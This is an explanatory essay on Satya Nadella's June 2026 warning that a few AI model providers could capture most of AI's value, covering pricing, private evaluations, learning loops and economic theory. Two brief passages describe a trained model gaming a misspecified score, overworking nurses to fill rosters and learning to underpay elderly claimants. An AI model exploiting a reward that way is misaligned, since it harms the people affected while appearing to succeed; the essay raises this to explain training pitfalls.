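# Satya Nadella's June 2026 warning that a few AI companies could hollow out whole industries

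## The June 2026 essay and the AI market it addressed

On Sunday 14 June 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published a long essay on the social network X titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He also posted it on his personal blog, SN Notebook, according to Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). The essay is about what happens to ordinary companies, from banks to software firms, when they all buy artificial intelligence from the same few suppliers. Nadella warned of a world in which every company is "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". The "models" are the large AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. The worry is that they take in what a company's people know and make it available to everyone, including the company's rivals. Nadella proposes that each company use its own records and judgment to build its own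 AI on top of the shared models. He calls an economy full of such companies a "frontier ecosystem".

IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'* put the essay at more than 28 million views soon after it appeared, and SmarterX's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Your AI Edge Is Humans Plus AI* later put it at more than 65 million. X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read to the end will be much smaller.

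### The layers of the AI business

An AI service reaches its user through a chain of sellers that starts with chip companies. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs processors that can do the huge number of multiplications a large model needs. Its main customers are companies that run data centres. They include cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft (through Azure) and Google, which rent out computing so customers don't need their own data centres. Building and equipping data centres takes a lot of capital. IBTimes UK, citing the financial data firm Barchart, put Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026 at about $190 billion.

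Model providers use that computing both to train models and to answer each question users ask. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead this layer. They sell to the public through chat services and to businesses through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Application sellers use the API to build products for particular jobs, such as drafting contracts for law firms. The next layer is the companies that just use AI in their work, which make up most of the economy.

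An insurer pays a software firm for a tool that handles claims, the software firm pays a model provider, the model provider pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips. Much of the argument over Nadella's essay is about how much of the insurer's money each company keeps. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. As The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic are building whole ranges of products around their models, so they compete with some of the software firms that buy from them.

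Model providers usually charge businesses by the token, a small unit of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word. They charge one price for the tokens a customer sends in and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. Suppose the prices are $3 and $15 per million. An insurer that sends in a claim file of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 1,000 pays 6 cents for the input and 1.5 cents for the output, or 7.5 cents in all. A company's bill can rise steeply even if the price of a token doesn't change, because it may start using AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way. If an agent takes 50 steps to handle the same claim, and at each one rereads the file and writes another 1,000 tokens, the insurer pays $3.75, before any discount the provider gives for repeated text.

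The alternative is a flat fee per employee, which is largely how Microsoft sells Copilot, its assistant for office work. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning* reported roughly 15 million paid subscribers. The seller covers the cost of heavy use under a flat fee, while the buyer pays for it under token pricing.

### What a company can own

Nadella's remedy depends on the difference between renting a model and having one. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's answers are good. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Its provider normally keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own computers or a cloud partner's, so a hospital that wants help with patient letters has to send the text out and rely on a contract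 to keep it private. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The hospital could run one on a computer in its own building without sending the letters out.

An *evaluation* is a test of how well a model does some piece of work. Model providers publish scores on standard tests, but an insurer can't learn much about how a model will handle claims from its score in competition mathematics. A *private evaluation* is one that a business runs for itself. An insurer might keep 500 old claims whose correct settlements it knows, and test every new model on them. The insurer has to keep these claims confidential, because a provider that obtained the answers could train a model on them, and the score would then measure memory. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, a firm that advises businesses on AI, fully agreed with Nadella on this point. Roetzer thinks the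 important question for a business is whether a new model does that business's work better than the last one did.

A *trace* is the record of what a person or an AI agent did to complete a task, including any corrections. When a travel agent rebooks a stranded passenger, the trace includes the flights the agent looked up, the offer the passenger turned down and the change a supervisor made before the ticket went out. Traces are valuable because most of this never gets into a manual, so it matters a good deal who keeps them.

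*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A housing association might train an open-weight model on 10,000 of its past letters to tenants, so that it drafts new letters in the house style without instructions to do so. This training changes the model's weights, whereas including a few old letters in a request does not, and the model keeps nothing from those letters after it answers.

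*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. A hospital that wants better rosters could have a model draft thousands of them and a program score each one for uncovered shifts and overtime. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high-scoring rosters. An *environment* is the setting in which the model practices, together with the scoring. Building one that rewards the right thing is hard. If the score counts only uncovered shifts, for example, the model will learn to fill them by overworking nurses.

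### June 2026

The essay came out in the same month that the companies it seemed to be about announced their first formal steps towards selling shares to the public. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI did the same a week later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) gave the latest private valuations as $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. Investors who pay such prices are betting that model providers will keep very large profits for years, which is close to the outcome Nadella was warning against. Telecom Live's *As OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs near, Microsoft's Satya Nadella tells every company* remarked that the timing made the message sting.

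The Miami Herald article, a reprint from the financial site TheStreet, reported that AI software costs had risen by 20% to 37% and that business customers were pushing back on prices. It did not give a period for the increase or break it down by product, so the figures show little more than that costs were rising.

Microsoft had made its own pitch on 2 June in San Francisco at Build, its annual conference for software developers. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again*, reported that Nadella proclaimed a "new paradigm" there. Three days later, Keating (2026), in *Microsoft Build 2026. Satya Nadella Keynote Executive Summary & Full Transcript*, wrote that the whole keynote rested on the idea that customers should stop merely consuming a frontier model and take part in a "frontier intelligence ecosystem" that they own and control. On the day of the keynote, Microsoft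 released seven models it had trained itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, published an article on building a "hill climbing machine", a phrase Nadella used again twelve days later for the AI system each company ought to build. The essay therefore restated Microsoft's pitch for the products it had just put on sale, without naming them. Microsoft also sells cloud computing and office software, and it is a shareholder in OpenAI and OpenAI's biggest financial backer.

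Anthropic has since gone public, while OpenAI has delayed its listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the biggest public offering on record. According to the terms Anthropic (2026) published the next day, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that the company would not rush, and by December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. It had also lowered the valuation it sought from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because interest was lower than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as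 Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Three claims that the coverage ran together

Commentators mostly read the essay as an attack on OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026), Battelle Media called it both a rebuke to those two companies and a call to arms for business in general, and wished Nadella had argued that individuals should have the same control over their knowledge as firms. Several writers noticed how well the argument suited Microsoft, including Ojha in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, who still thought Nadella was probably right. Roetzer wanted the idea to win but noted that Nadella did not mention that companies following his advice will need fewer people. A week after the essay, Nadella made the case again in a *Wall Street Journal* interview. He named no company there, but Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) put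 OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline.

The news reports were less precise about what Nadella had predicted. The headline of Sunil (2026), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of few AI giants 'destroying entire industries'*, is stronger than the essay, which speaks of hollowing out. An industry can be hollowed out, losing the profits, skills and jobs that sustained it, while its total output holds up. TechRadar's *'The last thing any of us want'* summarised the message as a warning against giving AI too much power, which is a different subject. *Nadella Warns Against AI Centralization and Hollowing Out of Industries* presents the capture of value by a few providers and the loss of industries' own knowledge as a single event. Nadella is partly responsible for this imprecision, since the essay also puts the two side by side, but it makes three separate claims, any of which could be true while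 the others are false.

One concern is *value capture*, the share of the value a technology creates that a given party keeps as profit. Nadella fears that a few model providers will keep nearly all of it. Suppose a tax advisory firm saves a million dollars a year by using AI. If only one provider's model is good enough, that provider can raise its price until it takes most of the million. The advisers would then be paying heavily for a tool, though they may still know their clients better than anyone else does.

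Another concern is that incumbents, the established companies that buy AI, will lose what sets them apart. Economists call this *commoditisation*. The usual example is a medicine whose patent has expired. Once anyone can make it, its price falls towards the cost of production. If every tax adviser can get the same advice from the same model, the price of their expertise will fall in the same way. This could happen without a dominant AI provider. If ten equally good models competed fiercely, both the providers and the advisers would earn little, and the gain would go to taxpayers. The Decoder noticed a change in Nadella's tone. In March 2025 he had said that the models were becoming commodities, but by June 2026 he was worried about the knowledge of the companies that use them.

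Nadella also made a political claim. He wrote that "there is no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries" and said that the political economy would not tolerate a few models taking all the value. This is a forecast about voters and governments, and it does not follow from the economics. People might accept very profitable AI companies if AI lowered their cost of living, or they might turn against AI for reasons unrelated to who profits. Nadella's own examples in his *Wall Street Journal* interview, as reported by the Miami Herald, were reasons of this second kind. He said the industry cannot tell people that white-collar jobs are gone, that AI might even be a weapon, and that data centres will take all the power.

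## Nadella's argument, step by step

Value capture, commoditisation and the political forecast are parts of one argument, though Nadella doesn't set it out in order. Nadella (2026), in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, begins with a question about companies in general: how will they keep learning, and keep differing from one another, when they all use AI that can pick up what they know? In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

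1. AI models can continuously absorb the expertise of people and organisations, and their providers can sell it to everyone.
2. A company's lasting advantage over its rivals is its tacit knowledge, the know-how that its people use every day and have never fully written down.
3. So a company that only rents models, and keeps nothing of what it teaches them, will lose its advantage.
4. If companies in every industry do this, most of the returns will go to the owners of a few models.
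5. Voters and governments will not tolerate that.
6. So an economy in which a few companies own the frontier models and everyone else just rents them is unstable.

Nadella's remedy is for every company to build some AI of its own.

### What he argues and what he asserts

Nadella states the absorption claim in half a sentence and presents it as already true. He had given a reason on 2 June, after his keynote at Build, in a joint recording for two technology podcasts. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, he said that a model needs only a few samples to learn what is new in someone's data, so companies have to work out how to protect theirs. If he is right, a provider wouldn't need an insurer's whole archive to learn how the insurer's best people work. That would make absorption feasible, but it doesn't show that any provider does it.

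The essay also leaves open how the expertise gets into the model. A provider might train on its customers' prompts and corrections. In a July essay about companies "paying twice" for AI, Nadella said that models learn this way (covered in Nolan 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). But a provider might also pay retired claims adjusters to write training examples, or find much of the same knowledge in textbooks and court records. Even if an insurer refuses to let a provider train on its files, it can't stop the provider from hiring adjusters.

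Nadella stated the premise about tacit knowledge more clearly in another interview from the same week. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he told Ben Thompson that a company's tacit knowledge is its "moat", meaning its protection against competitors. This fits a law firm better than an airport, which is protected by its runways, or a drug maker protected by a patent. An insurer is somewhere in between, because it needs good judgment about claims but also a licence and enough capital to pay out after a storm.

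When people correct an AI system, they in effect write down knowledge that nobody had written down before, and a model can absorb it. An adjuster who couldn't list the signs of an inflated repair bill will still replace the wrong figure in a draft with the right one, and a few thousand of these corrections make a fair record of how the adjuster thinks. Nadella told Latent Space that companies could never put human capital on the balance sheet because they had no way to capture tacit knowledge, and that they now can, with agents that learn from traces. A supplier who got hold of the same traces could copy the knowledge. This is the best idea in the argument, because it explains why AI might threaten a company in a way that earlier office software didn't.

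If a provider obtains the corrections, the insurer's rivals can soon buy the same judgment. Even if the provider learns nothing, an insurer that keeps no record of what its staff taught one model has to start again with the next. Feldstein (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)*, takes the essay to mean that companies exist to learn. According to the education researcher Stephen Downes, Feldstein compares this with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*, which explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of coordinating separate individuals. If Feldstein's reading is right, a company that leaves all its learning to a supplier has little reason to exist.

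The step from there to a few models taking most of the returns is the weakest in the essay. It holds only if companies have few providers to choose from, as the example of the tax advisers showed. Nadella assumes that they will. He warns that it will be politically unsustainable if all the value goes to only a few models, but he doesn't say how likely that concentration is.

Nadella relies on one comparison for the political step, with the industrial economies that outsourcing emptied in the first phase of globalisation. In the June interviews, he also asked Thompson why anybody would want the AI industry to succeed if it doesn't create opportunity. He told Latent Space that people need to see benefits in their own lives within 12 to 18 months, such as better health or a more efficient local shop, and that politicians should be winning elections because they argued for those benefits.

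He also has an economic reason for calling the arrangement unstable. Investors value a company partly for its *terminal value*, which is what its profits in the distant future are worth today. Nadella told Latent Space that he didn't see how a company could claim to have terminal value unless it could keep building its own intelligence on top of a platform that keeps improving. If the insurer couldn't do that, investors would have reason to pay only for its next few years of profits.

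### Human capital and token capital

In the essay, *human capital* is the knowledge, judgment, relationships, ingenuity and pattern recognition of a company's people, and *token capital* is the AI capability that the company builds and owns. The second name is a little misleading, because the tokens a company buys from a provider are an expense, like electricity, rather than an asset. Nadella gave Stratechery a stricter definition, saying that token capital is "some set of weights" rather than a bunch of API calls. By that standard, giving every employee the best available assistant doesn't create any token capital.

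Nadella insists that human capital only becomes more valuable as token capital grows, because people set the goals, connect ideas from different fields, build relationships and see which patterns matter. Without their direction, he says, "you have compute running in circles". Economists call two things *complements* when having more of one makes the other more useful, as with cars and roads. Nadella's reason supports the view that AI and some human direction are complements, but he asserts without argument that this holds for a company's people in general.

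Suppose an insurer has 40 adjusters who each settle 5 claims a day, and AI lets each settle 20. An adjuster's hour is now worth more to the insurer. But the insurer still receives 200 claims a day, and 10 adjusters can settle them all.

Nadella's own example, which he gave to Latent Space, comes from a fast-growing business. Microsoft had added more capacity to Azure in 15 months than in its first 15 years, and the same team had to run the network. The team built a system of AI agents to deal with the more than 500 fibre operators who repair the cables, and told management that it needed tokens rather than more staff. The agents handled extra work that the team could never have done by hand, but an insurer can't expect the number of burst pipes to grow as fast.

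Downes objects to the term "human capital" itself, writing that the people who matter in Nadella's account are the owners of companies, and that everyone else is capital they hold alongside token capital. The objection is strong because Nadella wants companies to capture what their employees know, which is what he fears model providers will do to companies. An insurance adjuster with 20 years of experience can ask for a good salary because nobody else can do the job as well. Once the insurer's own AI has learned from the adjuster's corrections, the insurer depends on the adjuster much less.

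### One turn of the learning loop

Nadella calls the remedy a *learning loop*, or a "hill climbing machine". In computing, hill climbing is a simple way to search for a good solution by making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) used the phrase for Microsoft's own AI laboratory, which is meant to get better with every cycle of computing, data and testing. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) later applied it to the combination of data, model and *harness*, the software that gives a model information and tools. Nadella told Thompson that each company should climb its own hill.

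A hypothetical insurer receives 48,000 claims for water damage a year. It first builds a private evaluation, for which three senior adjusters review 500 old claims and agree on the right settlement for each. The insurer then tests a rented frontier model on those claims, and the model gets 390 right, or 78%. Nadella told Latent Space that such an evaluation may be the most valuable intellectual property a company has. He considers public tests much less informative for buyers because developers can push up a model's score on any of them.

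The insurer now has the model draft a settlement for every new claim, and an adjuster approves or corrects each draft. Over three months the department handles 12,000 claims. If the model is wrong as often as it was in the test, the adjusters make 2,640 corrections. The insurer stores each correction in its own systems, together with the photographs, the policy and the steps the model took.

Some of the corrections go into a searchable knowledge base. One adjuster keeps noting that plaster in a certain type of 1960s house takes six weeks to dry, so repair quotes written any earlier come out too low. When a claim comes in for such a house, the system finds the note and includes it in the request to the model. Nadella says a knowledge base also uses tokens more efficiently. At $3 per million tokens, sending a 100,000-token claims manual with every request would cost 30 cents a time, or $14,400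 a year, while sending only the 1,500 relevant tokens would cost less than half a cent, or $216 a year.

The hardest part to build is the private reinforcement learning environment. Suleyman compares these environments to training gyms that only the customer can enter. The insurer's engineers copy its claims system and fill it with the three months of finished cases. They then have a smaller model, whose weights the insurer controls, settle the cases thousands of times. A program scores each attempt on whether the amount was right and whether the model relied on the right clause of the policy. Nadella told Latent Space that building such an environment was one of the hardest infrastructure problems even for Microsoft's Excel team, which needed specialists in distributed computing, and few claims departments employ such specialists.

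The insurer then tests the new model on the 500 claims the engineers kept out of training. It gets 440 right, or 88%, and replaces the rented model for routine work. Nadella says today's failures should keep changing the test, so the adjusters add some of the cases the model still gets wrong to the evaluation before the cycle repeats.

Nadella claims that the loop compounds, because each improvement produces better training data, which speeds up the next. The example gives some reason for doubt. In the second turn the adjusters make only 1,440 corrections per quarter, because the model is wrong less often, so the insurer has less to learn from. The remaining errors are harder, and correcting a hard case may well improve the model more than correcting an easy one. But hill climbing normally slows down near the top. The evaluation may also reward the wrong thing. If the insurer's senior adjusters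 have always paid elderly customers too little, it will count those settlements as correct, and the model will get steadily better at underpaying.

### The company veteran test

Nadella offers a test of whether a company controls its AI. The company should be able to replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its learning system. He gave Latent Space a more practical version, in which a company is in control if it can switch from model A to model B and still raise its score on its private evaluation.

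When the insurer changes models, it keeps its evaluation, stored corrections, knowledge base and training environment. It can't move the trained weights across, because they are specific to the old model, so it has to train the new one on the stored corrections. The insurer passes the test if, for example, its score drops from 440 to 420 on the day of the change and reaches 450 a month later. If the old model's provider had held the corrections and refused to hand them over, the insurer would be back near 390 with nothing to train on. Microsoft's products have to pass the same test, and Nadella agreed with Thompson that the deep customisation Microsoft was promoting worked only with its own MAI family of models.

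The test measures dependence on a supplier, not advantage over rivals. If a new frontier model gets 470 of the 500 claims right with no help from the insurer, the insurer can switch to it freely and passes the test. But so can every other insurer, and two years of corrections have given it no advantage over them. Nadella says that companies which build the loop early will have an advantage that is hard to copy, whatever new models can do. He doesn't argue for this, and it seems to conflict with the premise that models continuously absorb expertise. Both can be true only if models get a company's expertise mainly from that company's own data, in which case the company can protect itself by keeping the data private. If providers can get equivalent expertise elsewhere, the remedy frees companies from one supplier but does little to keep them different from each other.

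### Two firms or many

Nadella's remedy rests on an idea of what a platform is. He writes that he grew up with platforms that enable more value on top of them than they capture inside, which Battelle Media calls the "Gates Line", after Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. The examples he gave Latent Space were Adobe and Autodesk, which built their design software on Windows, and Nvidia, which built its programming system CUDA on Microsoft's graphics technology. He joked that Microsoft came out worse in Nvidia's case.

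The idea doesn't separate Microsoft from the model providers as clearly as he suggests. If an insurer saves $5 million with a model that costs it $1 million, the provider has also enabled more value than it kept. Sarah Guo, one of the podcast hosts, made the related point that the independent AI laboratories expect most of their revenue to come from their own products, such as coding tools, and that Microsoft sells its own products too. Nadella answered that a platform company may sell its own products as long as it doesn't stop others from having the same success. He thinks AI makes that harder to guarantee because a model can learn from the businesses that use it, whereas Windows didn't learn design from Autodesk's engineers.

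In the Stratechery interview, Nadella reduced the matter to how many firms there will be. He said a world with only two firms needs only two frontier models, but if there are going to be as many firms as today, or more, each will need token capital as well as human capital. Thompson asked whether a company would rather build up that advantage itself or give it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither of them gave a reason to expect many firms, and Nadella's case for expecting them rests on the belief that an economy with only a few would not last.

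### Who shares the worry

Several other technology executives said similar things before or soon after Nadella, but they were not all worried about the same step. Sridhar Ramaswamy runs Snowflake, which sells a cloud service for storing and analysing company data. In a February 2026 podcast, recalled in 董's Chinese-language news report *微软CEO警告：少数人工智能领域的赢家可能会摧毁“整个行业”*, he said that the big model developers want all the world's company data within easy reach, and that everyone else, Snowflake included, would become a dumb pipe that feeds data to their "brain". He fears that customers will drop software companies' agents and use a single agent that draws on all their data. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, a podcast from NBIM, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he ranked AI model companies as a bigger competitive threat than anyone else in technology. His worry is about who deals with the customer,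 and it could come true without any model learning a customer's trade.

According to 董, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management company Box, asked on LinkedIn in January 2026 how companies can stand apart when everyone has access to the same expert intelligence in law, strategy and science. His answer was *context*, meaning what a company knows about its own business. Levie explained in Foundation Capital's *The case for context graphs* that agents only work when they have this context, and that much of it is in the heads of the people who made past decisions, not in any database. Like Nadella, he expects early adopters to see compounding returns, but in a separate episode of Latent Space he described companies changing their work to suit the agents and said that most would take a while. Levie's version doesn't require anyone to take anything from customers, because the models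 already have the general expertise and a company has to compete on what the models lack.

The harshest version came in July from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software that runs AI on a client's data within the client's own systems. Nolan reported that Karp, speaking on CNBC, accused the AI laboratories of extracting their clients' data, processes and competitive edge while charging premium prices for tools that often aren't worth it. Karp said clients were privately "livid". Palantir followed with a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty", meaning an institution's control over its own data and models. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quoted its fourth point, "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate." Palantir and Nvidia had just extended a joint product that lets clients run Nvidia's open-weight models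 on networks cut off from the outside world, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the stock jumped 9%.

Karp and Nadella disagree about how AI should be priced. Palantir's manifesto criticizes companies that sell tokens for refusing to charge by the value they deliver. Nadella told both interviewers that customers like the idea of paying for results until they get them and find that they owe the seller something like a royalty. Nadella's argument is stronger for anyone worried about value capture. A provider that charges by the token gets the same payment whether the insurer saves $1 million or $10 million, while one that charges by value takes a share of the saving.

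David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called Karp "exactly right" on the *All-In* podcast. According to Nolan, Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have formed a duopoly that leaves companies too little leverage over their own data and infrastructure. This is relevant to the step Nadella leaves unexplained, since two dominant sellers could charge much more than ten could. Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded, invests in software companies, and the others all sell something that a company would buy if it took their advice. The four may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to sell.

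### The steps that need evidence

Nadella gives no data in the essay, so evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere. The most important question is how models acquire the expertise of particular businesses, because the value of his remedy depends on it. Part of the answer is in providers' contracts and training practices, and another part would come from companies that test every new general model against their own specialised system. If the general model catches up each time without seeing the company's data, private loops offer little lasting protection. If the specialised system stays ahead for years, either models are absorbing less than Nadella fears or keeping the data private works.

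The claim about returns depends on how much model providers earn after paying for computing and how much of the saving their customers keep. Whether the remedy is practical depends on what a loop costs a company without Microsoft's engineers. The political claim is the hardest to check in advance.

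## The opposing case that competition will spread the value

Nadella never explains why a few providers would keep most of the returns when other companies rent their models, and he used to say they wouldn't. In March 2025 he said that "the models are getting commoditized". As The Decoder recalled, he thought the real value was in products and the whole system around the models. People who still hold this view expect competition between models to push prices down until most of the gain goes to the businesses that use AI, or to their customers.

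### Why Nadella expected several winners

He had explained his reasoning a month earlier to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* (2025). When Microsoft was entering cloud computing, investors told Nadella that Amazon had already won. He disagreed because competing against Oracle and IBM had taught him that corporate IT departments want several suppliers. He expected them to treat models the same way. He also thought that an open-source alternative would always hold the closed models in check, as one had with Windows, and that governments would intervene if a private company's model became as powerful as some people predicted. He said the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not technology companies.

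This claim was narrower than the word "commoditized" suggests. Patel objected that people could once have called cloud computing a commodity too, yet its sellers went on to earn excellent margins. Nadella agreed that "at scale, nothing is commodity". He had meant only that no single model would win, and he hoped for a big market with room for a couple of winners, including Microsoft. But two winners can keep much of the value between them. Nadella sounded even less sure on 18 March 2025 in a talk to the investment firm Madrona, published as *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025). He said that in earlier shifts the lasting value went to whoever organised the user's experience, as search engines did for the web, and to more efficient infrastructure. He called the future of the models themselves "muddy".

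In November 2025 he made a sharper argument, telling Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a model company may suffer a "winner's curse". Economists use the term for auctions in which the highest bidder wins because it has overestimated the prize's value. Nadella used it more loosely. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he says a company can do all the hard work of building a model and still be "one copy away" from seeing it commoditised.

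The argument depends on a fairly capable open model always being available. A software company with good data can take a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of such a model's weights, train it further on that data and move most of its work to it. The company also needs a harness, or *scaffolding*. Nadella already liked a setting in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that automatically picks a model for each task. He said the maker of a tool like that will replace a provider that raises its prices.

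Buyers may not need a replacement of equal quality. At the Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft showed an agent it made for Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative. Nadella told Stratechery that a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion, and asked why anyone wouldn't use the smaller one. Microsoft picked the demonstration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, Nadella said that customers who pay by the token will look for such savings, which makes sense.

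Nadella's own remedy would help competition spread the value. As ProMarket pointed out, sellers have a harder time charging high prices when buyers can cheaply switch to a rival's product. If most companies could pass Nadella's company veteran test, model providers would lose much of the pricing power he fears.

### The case for the model companies

Dwarkesh Patel thought Nadella was picturing the models of 2025, which were doing tasks of a few minutes. Patel expected models to work alone for days. He argued that a provider could then charge thousands of dollars for what is in effect a coworker, able to use any software a person can use and to move a customer's files from one program to another. He also expected the scaffolding to matter less as the model improved, and asked why the scaffolding's makers should keep the margin. The technical half of this forecast has held up well, since by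 late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Dylan Patel added that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during 2025, even though it faced more competitors and more Chinese open models than ever. He also expected AI to be very good at moving companies off old software. That would weaken a common protection for established software sellers, since many customers stay only because leaving is so much trouble.

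Nadella said that the idea of building a successful company by putting a thin layer of software around someone else's model had "probably gotten debunked", and he accepted that a model far ahead of all the others would take the whole market. But he saw enough room for other companies to build something valuable on top of the models as long as several good ones compete and there is an open alternative.

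Dwarkesh Patel then asked about models that learn on the job. A human adjuster can't pass on 30 years of experience to every colleague overnight, but thousands of copies of one model could pool what they learn in thousands of workplaces. The provider with the most customers would have the best model, which would bring it more customers. Nadella said that if one model were the most widely used, saw all the data and kept learning, it would be "game set match". But he didn't expect this to happen in every field, country and type of business at once. He compared models to databases, since companies use several kinds of database.

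Seven months later he told Stratechery's Ben Thompson that he had once thought models might be like databases but that "they're really more than that". In 2025 he had said that models were becoming a commodity, but by the time of the interview Business Today was reporting his view that AI *should* become one. The competitors he had counted on were still there, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to Thompson and said there were many others. The change in his view therefore seems to be about what models can learn rather than how many companies sell them.

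Open models also remain a viable alternative. The best are still some months behind the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, August 2026) overstates their progress in reporting that Chinese open-weight models had caught up, but it also reports that they cost far less to run. How much a few months matter depends on the job. An insurer can settle routine claims with last spring's model, while a bank looking for holes in its security before criminals find them may pay almost anything for the newest.

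### How much inventors usually keep

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. One of his cases was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals that bought these complicated machines also needed training and repairs, which General Electric was much better placed to provide in the United States. EMI left the business within about eight years. Teece used the term *complementary assets* for whatever else a company needs to make money from an invention, such as a service network. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets that are hard to get.

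Nadella's argument about data and scaffolding applies the idea of complementary assets to AI. An insurer's licence and capital are also complementary assets, and a model provider would need years to acquire them. But other insurers have them too, and competition can lead insurers to pass any saving on to policyholders.

Microsoft's coding business shows the limits of the theory. Microsoft owns a very good complementary asset in GitHub, where even its competitors' customers store their code. Yet Dylan Patel estimates that GitHub Copilot's share of the market for AI coding tools fell from nearly all to less than a quarter in one year. Nadella told Thompson that the change came when Anthropic introduced a model and a new way of working, in which agents carry out whole tasks. Copilot's revenue still rose from about $500 million to about $1 billion a year, because the market had grown about tenfold.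 An incumbent can lose most of its share and still earn more, provided that demand for its product can grow that fast.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tried to measure how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators across the whole economy. If they kept none of it, prices would fall by as much as new technology cut costs, and profits wouldn't change. So he compared productivity with prices and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. In 2004, he estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them, and that they keep about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its life. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a 2005 revision, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

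If an innovation saves society $100 a year forever, and we discount future money at 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,111 today. If the innovator earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on, those earnings are worth about $24 today, or 2.2% of the total.

Investors expect AI companies to capture much more than 2.2% of the value of their innovations. At that share, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would require its innovations to be worth about $68 trillion to society, in a world that produces roughly $100 trillion a year. The comparison is rough, because a company's share price also covers an ordinary return on its investment, which Nordhaus leaves out. Nadella said at Madrona that to earn $100 billion a year on its data centres, the industry would have to create several times as much value for everyone else, which can't happen without broad economic growth.

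AI providers could plausibly keep more of the value than the average innovator. The 2.2% is an average across every kind of innovation, including many that anyone could copy within months, and exceptions such as a patented drug can earn their makers a larger share. The figure also depends heavily on how fast the innovator's profit shrinks. If it shrank by 5% a year instead of 20%, the same calculation would give the innovator 4.5% of the value. A lead in AI might last unusually long because a provider can use its best model to help build the next one, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the February 2025 interview. Even so, a provider would have to do many times better than past innovators to keep most of the value.

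Nordhaus concluded that most of the other 98% reaches consumers, so the companies that use the technology may not keep much of it. This is good for the public, but it doesn't help an insurer whose expertise has become cheap.

### Ten insurers

A hypothetical example shows how the two dangers differ. Ten insurers each spend $10 million a year on expert claims work, and a model can do each insurer's work for $2 million of computing. The insurers could therefore save $8 million each, or $80 million in total.

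Suppose first that many companies sell equally good models. Any seller that charges much more than $2 million loses its customers to a cheaper one, so the price settles near $2 million. The first insurer to switch keeps its $8 million for a while. Once the others switch too, the insurers compete for customers by cutting premiums, and policyholders eventually get most of the $80 million.

If only one company sells a good enough model, it can charge just under $10 million, because the insurers' only alternative is to keep paying their adjusters. The company earns nearly $8 million from each insurer, and premiums hardly change. Its bargaining position may even improve with time, because an insurer that has let its adjusters go would have to pay to recruit and train a new department on top of the original $10 million.

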